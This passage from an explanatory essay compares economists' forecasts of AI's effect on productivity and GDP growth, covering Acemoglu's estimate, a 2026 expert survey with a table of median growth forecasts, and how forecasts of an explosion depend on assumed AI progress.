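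The best-known example, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024), estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. It multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving. For instance, if AI cuts costs by 14% in 5% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.7% in total, or 0.07% a year over ten years. The result is small because Acemoglu considers most of the tasks that AI could take over either low in value or beyond what it can do reliably. This is a reasonable estimate of the gains from the AI available at the time, but it works as a ten-year forecast only if AI stops improving.

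O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the low forecasts consider only recent models such as GPT-4. AI has kept improving since then. On one measure of general ability they cite, GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 57% in 2025.

Economists can disagree widely about AI's effects even when they assume the same AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, like Acemoglu, started from what GPT-4 could do, but they arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times his figure. Both forecasts are still far from an explosion, and a forecaster has to assume much better AI to get from about one percentage point to 30.

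### What economists expect if AI does improve

To separate the two kinds of disagreement, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast American growth under different assumptions about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. In the "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

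| Group (median forecast) | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | Growth in 2025–29 if AI progress is rapid | Growth in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, but their growth forecasts are low even if it happens. In that scenario, the median economist sees only a 10% chance that growth will exceed 7% a year in the late 2040s. In the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040.

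The economists' main reason was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect a delay, especially since the scenario described what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. They are weaker reasons to expect growth of 3.5% two decades later, because machines that can do most physical and cognitive work could, unlike electric motors, also help to install themselves.

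Contrary to Cunningham, Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. That disagreement accounts for 16.1% of the total variation in the forecasts of GDP growth for 2030, while disagreement about how fast AI will improve accounts for only 0.3%. Most of the rest comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

The two findings can be reconciled. The median economist expects growth of 2.0% if AI progress is slow and 3.3% if it is rapid. With a gap of only 1.3 percentage points, disagreement about which scenario will happen can't produce much disagreement about growth. Cunningham compared published forecasts, some of which put growth far higher if AI becomes very capable, so whether someone expects that kind of AI makes a large difference to the growth they predict.

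The survey has weaknesses as evidence about the future. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 121. They think the prominent display of past growth on the survey page may have kept forecasts close to the historical record. They also acknowledge that respondents may have interpreted the same scenario differently. A follow-up panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely, but its economic forecasts hardly differed. Both surveys ended before AI's mathematical results in the autumn.

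### How to read "soon" and "not imminent"

Forecasts that an explosion is not imminent apply to different levels of AI. Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI like that of 2024 won't cause one. Almeida and colleagues forecast that one won't come without AGI. Many economists in the survey go further and say that even AI that outperforms people at most tasks wouldn't cause one. Better AI is enough to make Acemoglu's estimate out of date, while it would take AGI to do that to Almeida and colleagues' forecast. Only growth figures could refute the surveyed economists' view, and the earlier calculations show that this would take years.

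Predictions that an explosion will come soon are usually conditional too. The six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation start only when AI takes over software research, so a calendar date also requires a forecast of AI progress. Those forecasts have changed a lot. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. If we use that date as a rough stand-in for the start of the simulation, the six years end in 2068 under the 2020 forecast and in 2038 under the 2026 one.

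The date moved 30 years closer in six years, though the growth model did not change. It could move back as far if progress stalls. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. Their uncertainty therefore covers both an imminent explosion and one decades away.
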